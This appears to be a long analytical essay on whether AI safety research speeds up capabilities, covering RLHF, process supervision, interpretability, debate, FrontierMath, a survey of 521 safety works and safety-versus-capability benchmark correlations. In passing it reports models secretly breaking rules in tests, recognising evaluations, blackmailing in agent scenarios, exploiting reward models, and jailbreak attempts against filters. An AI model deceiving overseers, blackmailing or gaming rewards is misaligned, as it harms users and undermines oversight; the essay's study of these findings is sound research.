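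The argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway is also a problem for people who defend it as safety work. A commenter told Christiano that, if he was right about this, his research had done no good either. He replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. This is reasonable, but it applies to the commercial gains as well as the safety gains. Christiano thought the best argument that his work hadn't had much impact was that the more ambitious methods he hoped to build on RLHF mostly did not work with GPT-3. Safety researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

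Since then RLHF has become routine. A dataset of events and funding in AI safety records 25 papers on the method posted to arXiv, the main preprint site, in 2021, 275 in 2023, and 1,777 by 2025. These counts come from a keyword search that also picks up closely related methods, such as those that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably helped spread RLHF as much as it had benefited from it.

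### Process supervision

OpenAI's work on rewarding correct steps of reasoning produced a more easily measured gain in capability. Its safety aims were to get reasoning that people could check and to avoid teaching a model to exploit the scoring.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They used these labels to train a reward model, built from GPT-4, to predict the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a 95 percent chance of being right at every step would therefore score about 60 percent. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on final answers alone.

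Lightman and colleagues then had another model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and had each reward model choose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the one trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the two reward models scored 72.9 and 63.8 percent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision at about 8 percent and treats it as one of several ways to improve an existing model.

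The large reward models learned from different data, so the comparison was not entirely fair. But the model trained on final answers still performed worse, even though it had about ten times as many solutions to learn from. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave both methods the same solutions and used their best reward model in place of human labellers. Rewarding steps again produced better results, whatever the amount of data.

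OpenAI based its claim of a negative alignment tax on these results. Companies are tempted to skip a safer method if it lowers performance, so Lightman and colleagues hoped the higher scores would lead more of them to adopt process supervision.

Their experiments tested only the claim about performance. The researchers were testing how well the reward model could choose among solutions, so they did not use the step-by-step rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. They therefore did not find out whether such rewards make a model reason more honestly or teach it to write steps that merely look correct. A LessWrong commenter on OpenAI's announcement objected that the results were about capability and connected to safety only by analogy, which seems right. The argument that the method is safer is plausible, but the measured benefit was that OpenAI's system got more mathematics problems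 right.

The gain would probably have come anyway, because two leading laboratories were studying the method within a year of each other. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had published a similar comparison in 2022, using school arithmetic problems, and found the two methods about equally accurate. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study used too little step-by-step feedback to show the difference. Independent discovery is also more likely when a safety method improves performance (a "negative alignment tax"), because product teams have their own reasons to look for such methods.

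Process supervision also did not become as widespread as RLHF. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it listed reward models for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define and hard to judge automatically, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model. R1 learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers, the approach that process supervision was meant to improve on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed and is hard to inspect, and proposes replacing it with checks that a program can carry out. However, DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning itself for its later proof-writing model.

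### Induction heads and the H3 model

Interpretability research is meant to let people inspect a model's reasoning for signs of danger. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described a small mechanism called an induction head, which they found in many language models. When a word is repeated, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever came next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just written "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" more likely. The researchers argued that this mechanism may account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

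A few months later, a group of academic researchers used the idea to design a new kind of language model. A Transformer compares every word in a text with every earlier word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models instead keep a running summary of the text so far. They need less computation on long texts but were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason using two artificial tasks, one based on induction heads. Transformers solved both almost perfectly, while the existing state-space models did badly on at least one. The group then designed a layer, H3, that could recall earlier words and compare them with later ones. H3 nearly matched Transformers on ordinary text, and a small hybrid that kept two of the Transformer's attention layers did slightly better than a pure Transformer.

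In this case, other people used a finding from safety research to diagnose a weakness and fix it, much as one would expect from the argument from understanding. The finding also influenced Mamba (2023), a successor to H3 that was likewise tested on an induction-head task. AI21 and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

Still, the interpretability finding was one of several contributions to H3. The second task, recalling which items belonged together, came from older work on memory in neural networks. Researchers already knew that state-space models lagged behind Transformers, and could have discovered the reason by other means. Most of H3's speed came from better ways of running the calculation on a graphics chip, which did not depend on interpretability.

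Some safety researchers answer that such cases are rare. On LessWrong in 2023, one of them asked for a single substantial advance in the state of the art to which interpretability had made a decisive contribution. Another person suggested Hyena, a design that, like others, descended from H3, and whose designers cited work on induction heads. Hyena was promising at the time, but no leading model used it. The public record does contain few such cases relative to the amount of interpretability research. But it is less informative than it was, because the companies with the strongest models no longer publish full accounts of how they build them. Christiano otherwise thinks people exaggerate these side effects, but he also expected that work that really explains what models do would often have some.

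### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent can point out its flaws.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate between AI systems on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a handful of pixels. Two debaters could see the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

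The experiment showed that a judge who could see very little of the picture could often get the truth out of better-informed systems with opposing interests, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The 30-point rise in accuracy was not a gain in general capability, because the debaters already had all the information. An ordinary classifier that sees the whole picture recognises these digits more than 99 percent of the time, so the debate did worse than a standard method would have.

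In a later test with language models, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. As in the earlier test, nobody ended up knowing more than the debaters knew at the start.

Debate could still contribute to capability if developers used the judge's verdicts as a training reward for problems whose answers nobody can check. Debate would then be a considerable commercial advantage as well as a safety technique. But progress has been slow. Christiano expected debate to start working with fairly small language models, and later said his estimate of the model size was off by about a factor of a hundred.

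### FrontierMath

Benchmarks are a different case because a benchmark does not make any model better by itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new and very difficult mathematics problems. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

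OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known this. Critics complained that people who thought they were contributing to an independent measure of AI progress had helped a developer improve its AI. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the institute should have been more open with contributors, but said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set as a check.

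The public version of o3 solved about 10 percent of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time per problem, and the set of problems had changed, so the result does not show that OpenAI had cheated.

A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Developers often have to choose between versions of a model, and hard problems with known answers help them choose well. FrontierMath probably helped OpenAI in this way, although nobody has shown how much. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians directly to write such problems, and its willingness to pay for FrontierMath suggests that it would have. The case is even weaker as evidence about safety research, because Epoch presented FrontierMath as a measure of mathematical ability. It counts as safety work only if one thinks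 society needs to know how fast AI is advancing in order to prepare.

### Safety work with no visible gain

These cases are well known because people suspected the research had made AI more capable, so they are a poor guide to how often safety research does that. Plenty of safety work has raised no such suspicion. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately altered pictures usually makes it less accurate on unaltered ones.

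In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built filters that check what users ask a model and what it writes back. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The protected model needed about 24 percent more computing and refused harmless requests slightly more often. These drawbacks are an ordinary alignment tax, and the filters did not make the model more capable.

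In another example, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate at which it secretly broke rules in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The training discouraged something the model could already do. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, which casts doubt on how much safer it became but does not suggest that it became more capable.

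An interpretability method that Anthropic published in May 2026 translates a model's internal activity into readable text. When Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Testers need to know this, but it is hard to see how the finding would help anyone build a better model. The method itself could help, because developers could use it to find out why a model gets something wrong. The induction-head work also had no obvious commercial use when it first appeared.

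Christiano objects that even robustness and honesty research have commercial effects, because companies won't use a system that is unreliable or confidently wrong. By that standard the filters helped too, since a company with good filters can release a stronger model. His critics reply that making a product easier to sell is different from making a model more intelligent, and that extra sales speed up AI much less than direct work on capabilities does. Both points seem correct, so people can agree about what research did and still disagree about whether it advanced capabilities.

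Christiano also estimates that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and took no care to avoid helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He thinks people worried about AI risk had a far larger effect by helping OpenAI train GPT-3, but they did that as deliberate capabilities research. The Transformer, on which GPT-3 depended, came from language researchers at Google with no connection to alignment. His estimate assumes that safety researchers are, on average, less effective at advancing capabilities than people who are trying to. Habryka objects to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that individual products have very uneven effects, so one success on the scale of ChatGPT can outweigh everything else in the average.

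## Does safety research need the most capable models?

Safety research may also depend on advances in capabilities. Leading AI companies argue that safety researchers need the newest and most capable models, and companies that warn about the dangers of AI use this to explain why they build it. If they are right, a company that fell behind its competitors would lose much of its ability to do useful safety research. Otherwise, most of that research could continue on older models.

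### The laboratories' claim

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the fullest case that safety research needs the most capable models. It grants that researchers might in principle do good experimental work on small models, but doubts that they can in practice, because large models differ in kind from small ones and models sometimes change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic adds that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems of nearly human ability. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by a written set of principles. Because the company worries mostly about future models, it wants to know how its methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of that, and Anthropic expects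 that it can come only from large models.

Anthropic believes that using another company's model over the internet would not be enough, because researchers who study a model's internal workings or retrain it need the model itself. The company therefore builds its own. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, treats a shortage of computing power or a failed training run as a threat to the company's safety work.

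Anthropic admits that this creates a difficult trade-off. Safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with outdated systems. Its practice was less strict than its argument. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also thought small models were the right ones for studying some of the most worrying traits, such as deception. It planned to train these traits into models too weak to do much damage, and said that it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

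Some of its reasons also support a weaker conclusion, that a method may need a certain level of ability but not the best model in the world. Debate needed much larger models than Christiano had expected, but models of that size did not stay at the frontier for long.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the looser claim that safety and capabilities are correlated in many ways. Altman called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about them separately and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The last point is weak evidence that safety research needs such models, because if a company gives its safety researchers its best models, their best work will naturally use them. Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, so he evidently thought that people could tell the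 two apart.

### The opposing view

That last sentence was missing from Altman's draft, which he had sent to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares agreed that safety and capabilities are often connected, and that even interpretability is linked to capabilities to some degree. But he thought capabilities were so far ahead that if they stopped advancing, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do. They could do that work without advancing the frontier, and keep private whatever might help others to advance it. He warned that continuing at the current ratio of capabilities to alignment, or even a slightly better one, would kill everyone. He also suspected that OpenAI's plan to learn by releasing a series of ever stronger systems was a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of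 advancing capabilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that capabilities were "running vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, and even of anyone's understanding of the systems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has similarly argued that capabilities progress is exponential or faster while safety progress is linear or constant, so the gap keeps growing. Someone could agree with both men about the size of the gap and still think that researchers need frontier models to close it. Soares went further and claimed that researchers have plenty to do without such models.

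A reader of Anthropic's post raised a different problem. Anthropic wants to study large models because it expects to be surprised by them. Scaling up quickly to look for surprises is fine if alignment is fairly easy and deception is obvious when it appears, but that is the case where safety research matters least. If alignment is very hard and deception appears abruptly, scaling up quickly is likely to bring about the danger before anyone understands it.

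### A count of 521 safety works

The two views lead to different expectations about published research. If safety research needs the most capable models, as the laboratories say, important results should come mostly from leading companies working on their own closed models shortly before or after release. If it does not, universities and non-profits should produce a lot of safety research using theory or downloadable models, and people should make important discoveries on models years behind the best.

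In 2026 a researcher on LessWrong set out these predictions and tested most of them, though not the one about timing, on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The works came from three editions of an annual survey of the field, most recently *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-sol scored how far each work's central result depended on a frontier model. It was given the text, the publication date, the models used in the work, and information about the most capable model of the time. It could not score 44 works, which left 477.

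| Score | Meaning | Example | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | Mathematical definitions and proofs about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted (2022) | 59 (12.4%) |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | A training method that protects models against unforeseen failures, demonstrated on two specialised models and a small downloadable chatbot, Llama-2-7B-chat (2024) | 248 (52.0%) |
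| 3 | Stronger models improved the research, but weaker ones also showed the central result | Tests in which models working as agents resorted to blackmail (2025) | 157 (32.9%) |
| 4 | The result required a frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about written safety rules before answering (2024) | 13 (2.7%) |

Many more than 13 works used a frontier model, but using one was not enough to earn the top score. The blackmail tests included o3 and Claude Opus 4, two of the leading models at the time. But DeepSeek-R1, which the classifier labelled as below the frontier, blackmailed someone in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario. Testing the stronger models made the finding more relevant to the systems companies were selling, but researchers could have discovered the behaviour without them.

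Almost two thirds of the works (64.4 percent) therefore needed neither a frontier model nor the help of a stronger one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research in general requires frontier models. But stronger models helped with a third of the works, so it doesn't follow that capability is irrelevant.

Influential research depended on frontier models somewhat more often than other research. Among the 96 scored works with the most citations per year, 7.3 percent depended on a frontier model and another 47.9 percent benefited from stronger models. This highly cited group includes seven of the 13 frontier-dependent works, compared with 43 of the 307 works that scored 1 or 2. Frontier-dependent works were thus almost four times as likely to be highly cited as works that scored 1 or 2, but this estimate is based on only seven highly cited papers.

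Frontier laboratories also contributed to a larger share of the highly cited works (52.0 percent) than of all works with known affiliations (36.3 percent). Their works depended on frontier models more often than other works did (6.1 percent against 1.1 percent, or nine works against three). Even so, 47.3 percent of the laboratories' published safety research scored 1 or 2, meaning that it did not require their better access to frontier models.

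Most researchers who experimented on models used both downloadable and closed ones. They did so in 64.2 percent of the works whose model access could be compared, and in 72.0 percent of the highly cited ones. Works that used only downloadable models made up 25.8 percent of the total but 12.9 percent of the highly cited group. Works that used only closed models available over the internet were only slightly more common among the highly cited (11.8 against 8.2 percent). Influential researchers therefore seem to have tested their ideas on a wide range of models, which is a different advantage from having the most capable one.

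The differences between kinds of safety research were larger than any of these:

- In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5 percent of works scored 3, and this was the only subfield in which the median work did. People who want to know what the newest systems do have to test the newest systems.
- In interpretability, 86.5 percent of the 104 works scored 1 or 2. Researchers can often study a mechanism in a small model, as they did with induction heads.
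- In theory and agent foundations, all 43 works scored 1 or 2, most of them 1.
- Control and monitoring had the largest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9 percent. A method for containing an untrustworthy model is hard to test on a model too weak to get around it.

As with the argument from understanding, the answer depends on the kind of research. A company's control researchers may need the latest model, while a mathematician working on safety may not, so general statements about what "safety research" needs are not very helpful.

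### How much the count can show

The scores are subjective ratings by a language model, and the researcher checked only ten of them by hand. Five matched the researcher's own scores. The other five differed by one point, always between a 2 and a 3, and the language model's score was higher in four of them. The model tended to give a 3 whenever a stronger model improved some measurement, whereas the researcher kept a work at 2 if a weaker model had already established its main claim. The true share of works that stronger models helped may therefore be below 32.9 percent.

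None of the ten works scored 4, so this check provides almost no evidence about the most important category. Even if a tenth of all safety works needed a frontier model, a random sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time. Scoring the same 100 works under three sets of instructions was a more useful test. No works fell in the top category under the normal instructions or under a version that leaned against frontier dependence, and 5 percent did under a version that leaned towards it. Frontier dependence is rare under all three, but the figure of 2.7 percent depends a good deal on how the instructions are worded.

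The instructions make a score of 4 hard to get because they require a work to provide evidence that a frontier model was necessary, not just helpful. Few researchers would think to collect such evidence, since it means repeating an experiment on weaker models to show that it fails. The classifier also seems to have applied this rule inconsistently. It gave the o1 paper a 4 because no weaker model in that paper had established the result, which doesn't show that a weaker model couldn't have. The strict rule would make the count of frontier-dependent works too low, while lapses in applying it would make the count too high, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

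The source list also has weaknesses. In a comment on the *Shallow review*, someone whose work it covered reported that three entries had correct links but made-up titles, apparently written by a language model, and that a critique listed alongside them did not exist. A wrong title matters little if the classifier read the right paper, but nobody knows how many other entries had problems. The results also mostly describe a single year, since 268 of the 477 scored works date from 2025. This may be because the review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800 in 2025.

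Citations are a poor measure of importance. Citation rates vary by field, and scholarly indexes often miss reports and blog posts. A paper about a famous company's well-known model will also attract readers for reasons unrelated to its value for safety. The laboratories' share of highly cited work could reflect publicity, larger budgets or good hiring as easily as access to better models.

A more serious gap is that the dataset contains only published work. A company that finds a problem in an unreleased model may fix it without publishing a paper. Unpublished research inside the laboratories seems the most likely to depend on frontier models, so the true share of safety research that depends on them is probably higher than the share in the dataset.

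#### Frontier models and progress in general

The main difficulty in interpreting the scores is that a paper can succeed without the best model of its day and still depend on years of progress in capabilities. Llama-2-7B-chat was a weak model by 2024, but nobody had a chatbot like it in 2019. DeepSeek-R1 was behind the best models when it produced blackmail, but a model like GPT-2 could hardly have processed the scenario. The researcher defined the laboratories' view as the claim that safety insights become available once capabilities reach a certain level, whereas the four-point scale measures only whether a work needed the highest level available at the time. Only the 12.4 percent of works that scored 1 are clearly independent of how capable AI models had become.

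The results over time fit this reading. Of the works from 2019 to 2022, 88.0 percent scored 1 or 2. That share fell to 61.3 percent in 2023, probably because researchers now had capable chatbots to experiment on, and then changed little through 2025. The frontier-dependent share fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent, or about five works, in 2025. The arrival of chatbots seems to have made a lot of new safety research possible, and the large improvements that followed did not make researchers more dependent on the best model. So the laboratories can fairly say that capabilities research has helped safety research, but it doesn't follow that a particular safety researcher has to work for a frontier company, or that such a company has to stay at the frontier.

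The published record also favours questions that researchers could answer. If the remaining problems need stronger models, the record would look much as it does now, because nobody can publish a result that isn't yet possible. Anthropic's main worry in 2023 was about systems of nearly human ability, and papers from 2019 onward can't settle what those systems will require. Soares's claim that there is a backlog of alignment work is somewhat easier to support. The many successful studies on ordinary models suggest that there was useful work to do on them, but they don't suggest that many years of it remain.

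Commenters on the LessWrong forum have given reasons to expect the need for frontier models to grow. One compared safety research on old models to trying to make a Boeing 787's jet engines more reliable with only Second World War propeller planes to work on. The same commenter supposed that a safety method has a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models, so its expected value falls by a quarter unless someone checks it on the new models. If the failures are independent, a method that goes unchecked for three generations has only a 42 percent chance of still working. The 25 percent figure is made up, but methods do need to be checked on new models. This need is smaller than the laboratories' claim implies, because researchers could develop a method on cheap models and get access to a frontier model only to test it.

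Another commenter recalled that before the GPT models, language researchers spent years training small networks for particular tasks, and that general-purpose models later made much of this work obsolete. Safety methods for today's models could become obsolete too. This worry is reasonable for methods but less so for mathematical results, which remain true whatever kind of AI people build.

### Less time with each generation

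Faster progress could be bad for safety research even if the laboratories are right that this research depends on frontier progress. *Against racing to AGI* grants that stronger models may eventually do some of the research themselves, but points out that faster progress leaves researchers less time with each generation of models.

This holds even if better models make researchers much more productive. Suppose, for example, that researchers make one safety advance a year with the first generation of models, two a year with the second and four a year with the third. By the time the fourth generation arrives, they will have made 14 advances if each generation lasts two years, but only seven if each lasts one.

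After three years, the faster path has produced seven advances and the slower path only four, which is a point in favour of speed. Racing therefore gives more safety research by a given date, but less by the time AI reaches a given level of ability. The second comparison matters more if the danger comes from what the systems can do, as most people in this debate believe. The 521 works suggest that researchers often go on studying older models, but this only helps with questions whose answers can wait.

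Competition may also reduce the amount of safety research, since a company in a race has reason to put its people and AI systems to work on capabilities instead. It can make finished research less useful too. Much safety research tests whether models are dangerous, and a company gains little from learning that its next model is unsafe if it feels unable to stop. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same point about control methods, which most researchers expect to work only on models below some level of ability. Laws and international agreements, which are also part of making AI safe, take time to negotiate, and faster progress in AI would not speed up the negotiations to match.

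Although he works at Anthropic, Carlsmith also argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written in a personal capacity, that the time available for alignment research matters even if AI systems do most of the work. He thinks automating this research is very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. He also warns that the strictest proposals for slowing AI development could stop the alignment research they are supposed to make time for.

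Carlsmith notes that a company could drop out of the race on its own and keep publishing safety research. It could probably spend more of its resources on safety that way, but it would fall behind the frontier. Judging by the 521 works, falling behind would be a small setback for a team working on theory or interpretability, and a considerably larger one for a team that evaluates new models or tests ways to contain them.

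## Can progress in safety be measured apart from progress in capability?

Disputes about particular cases usually depend on what would have happened anyway, which nobody can observe. Ren and colleagues instead measured whether the models that do best on general benchmarks also do best on safety benchmarks. They were worried about safetywashing, or presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. For example, a larger model may score higher on a test of truthfulness or ethics, and the company that trained it can announce this as a safety improvement although it did nothing specifically for safety.

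### The method

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that no test would count for more because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 standardised scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score. Models that are good at one test are usually good at the others, so this one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants, it accounted for 78 percent.

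Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Every safety score was arranged so that higher meant safer.

This small example uses invented numbers for five models on two general tests and two safety tests. One safety test is an ethics quiz, and the other measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

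| Model (invented) | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | −1.5 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | 55 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 85 | 50 |

The average knowledge score is 60, with a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model A is 0.71 standard deviations below average in knowledge. It is 1.41 standard deviations below average in mathematics. Because there are only two tests and their scores tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, at 0.71 each. A's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × (−1.41), or about −1.5.

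For n models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On the ethics quiz only B and C change places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On the jailbreak test the ranks differ by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so S is 20 and the correlation is 0. A company could probably raise its ethics score just by building a more capable model, but that would not reliably raise its jailbreak score.

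Ren and colleagues used two comparisons to decide what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.82. The general capability benchmarks in their study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability is in that range is about as closely related to it as one capability test is to another. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

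### What rises with capability and what does not

These are the main results for chat models:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench (graded conversations) | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 |
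| | QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 0.89 |
| Older tests with tricky or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
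| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

(The figure for calibration is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and not with the capabilities score.)

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlate highly with capability. They advised safety researchers to focus on problems that making models larger will not solve by itself.

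Even within a single subject, some safety measures improve with capability and others do not. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they behaved worse in the adventure games and were more likely to flatter users. They did better on the older tricky-text tests but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments for and against treating each field as separate from capability, and say that such arguments predict the correlations poorly.

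Whether a calibration score also reflects capability can depend on the measure. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The score is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, and this second term shrinks as p rises above 0.5. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. A developer could therefore report better calibration on this measure after improving only accuracy.

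### Comparing models and testing techniques

A correlation across models is weak evidence about what a particular technique does. Suppose a new training method adds 10 points to every model's ethics score in the invented table and doesn't change the general scores. The models stay in the same order, so the correlation is still 0.9, even though the method improved ethics without improving capability.

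Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the Brier score may isolate calibration well enough for comparing techniques on one model, but is misleading for comparing different models. They don't expect researchers to keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on image classifiers used robustness measures that corrected for general accuracy, and later work drifted away from them. This is a good reason to distrust a company's claim that its new model is safer because it scores higher, but not a reason to think that a technique tested properly on one model is capabilities research.

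Honesty, for example, can be improved without using more computing to train a model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, honesty had a correlation of −0.60 with the computing used for training, even though accuracy improved. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, which raised the honesty of one fixed model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent.

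The correlation also doesn't measure how much a property improves. If the five invented ethics scores ran from 42 to 46 in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9, but nobody would expect larger models to solve the problem soon. Ren and colleagues therefore also considered the slope, or how far the safety score rises as capability rises. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a more direct comparison, using an exponent for how fast the burden of each risk grows relative to capability. An exponent above 1 means the burden is growing faster than capability, which may be true of some risks and not others. The paper's first measurements do not settle whether it is true for the leading assistants.

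A property that improves with capability can still be a real safety property. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. A high correlation with capability casts doubt only on the developer's claim to have done something special for safety.

### Poor tests can look independent

A low correlation between safety scores and capability may just mean that the safety benchmark is bad. If a benchmark scored models by coin flip, its correlation with capability would be near zero. Smaller amounts of noise also lower the correlation. In the standard statistical model of measurement error, a true correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.4 if three quarters of the variation in the safety scores is noise. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They found that most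 models already scored around 100 percent on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, so it showed little difference between them.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and found a clearer case in one of them, R-Judge. In this benchmark, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe. The main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 53 percent of the time, for an F1 of 0.69. This was better than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

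The same benchmark can look either dependent on capability or independent of it, depending on the measure used. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but when Wang and colleagues measured only how often models recognised harmless records, the correlation was 0.16. Both figures are valid, because catching danger and avoiding false alarms are different skills. But someone could pick whichever measure gave the result they wanted, and a reader who saw only the correlation would not know.

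The format of a test may matter as well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled tests that used another model to judge free answers. Many of the tests that correlate highly with capability in Ren and colleagues' table have fixed answers, as do most of their capability benchmarks, so format may explain some of the correlation. It can't explain all of it, since MT-Bench uses free conversation and still correlates highly with capability.

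### Newer models and different results

The strongest models in Ren and colleagues' study, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, date from 2024 and are now old. The main analysis also left out closed models such as GPT-4o for technical reasons. The general capabilities score has held up well since then. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation among a newer set of frontier models. How that score relates to safety is less settled.

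Desai and colleagues confirmed part of the earlier finding with 53 models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. The overall findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

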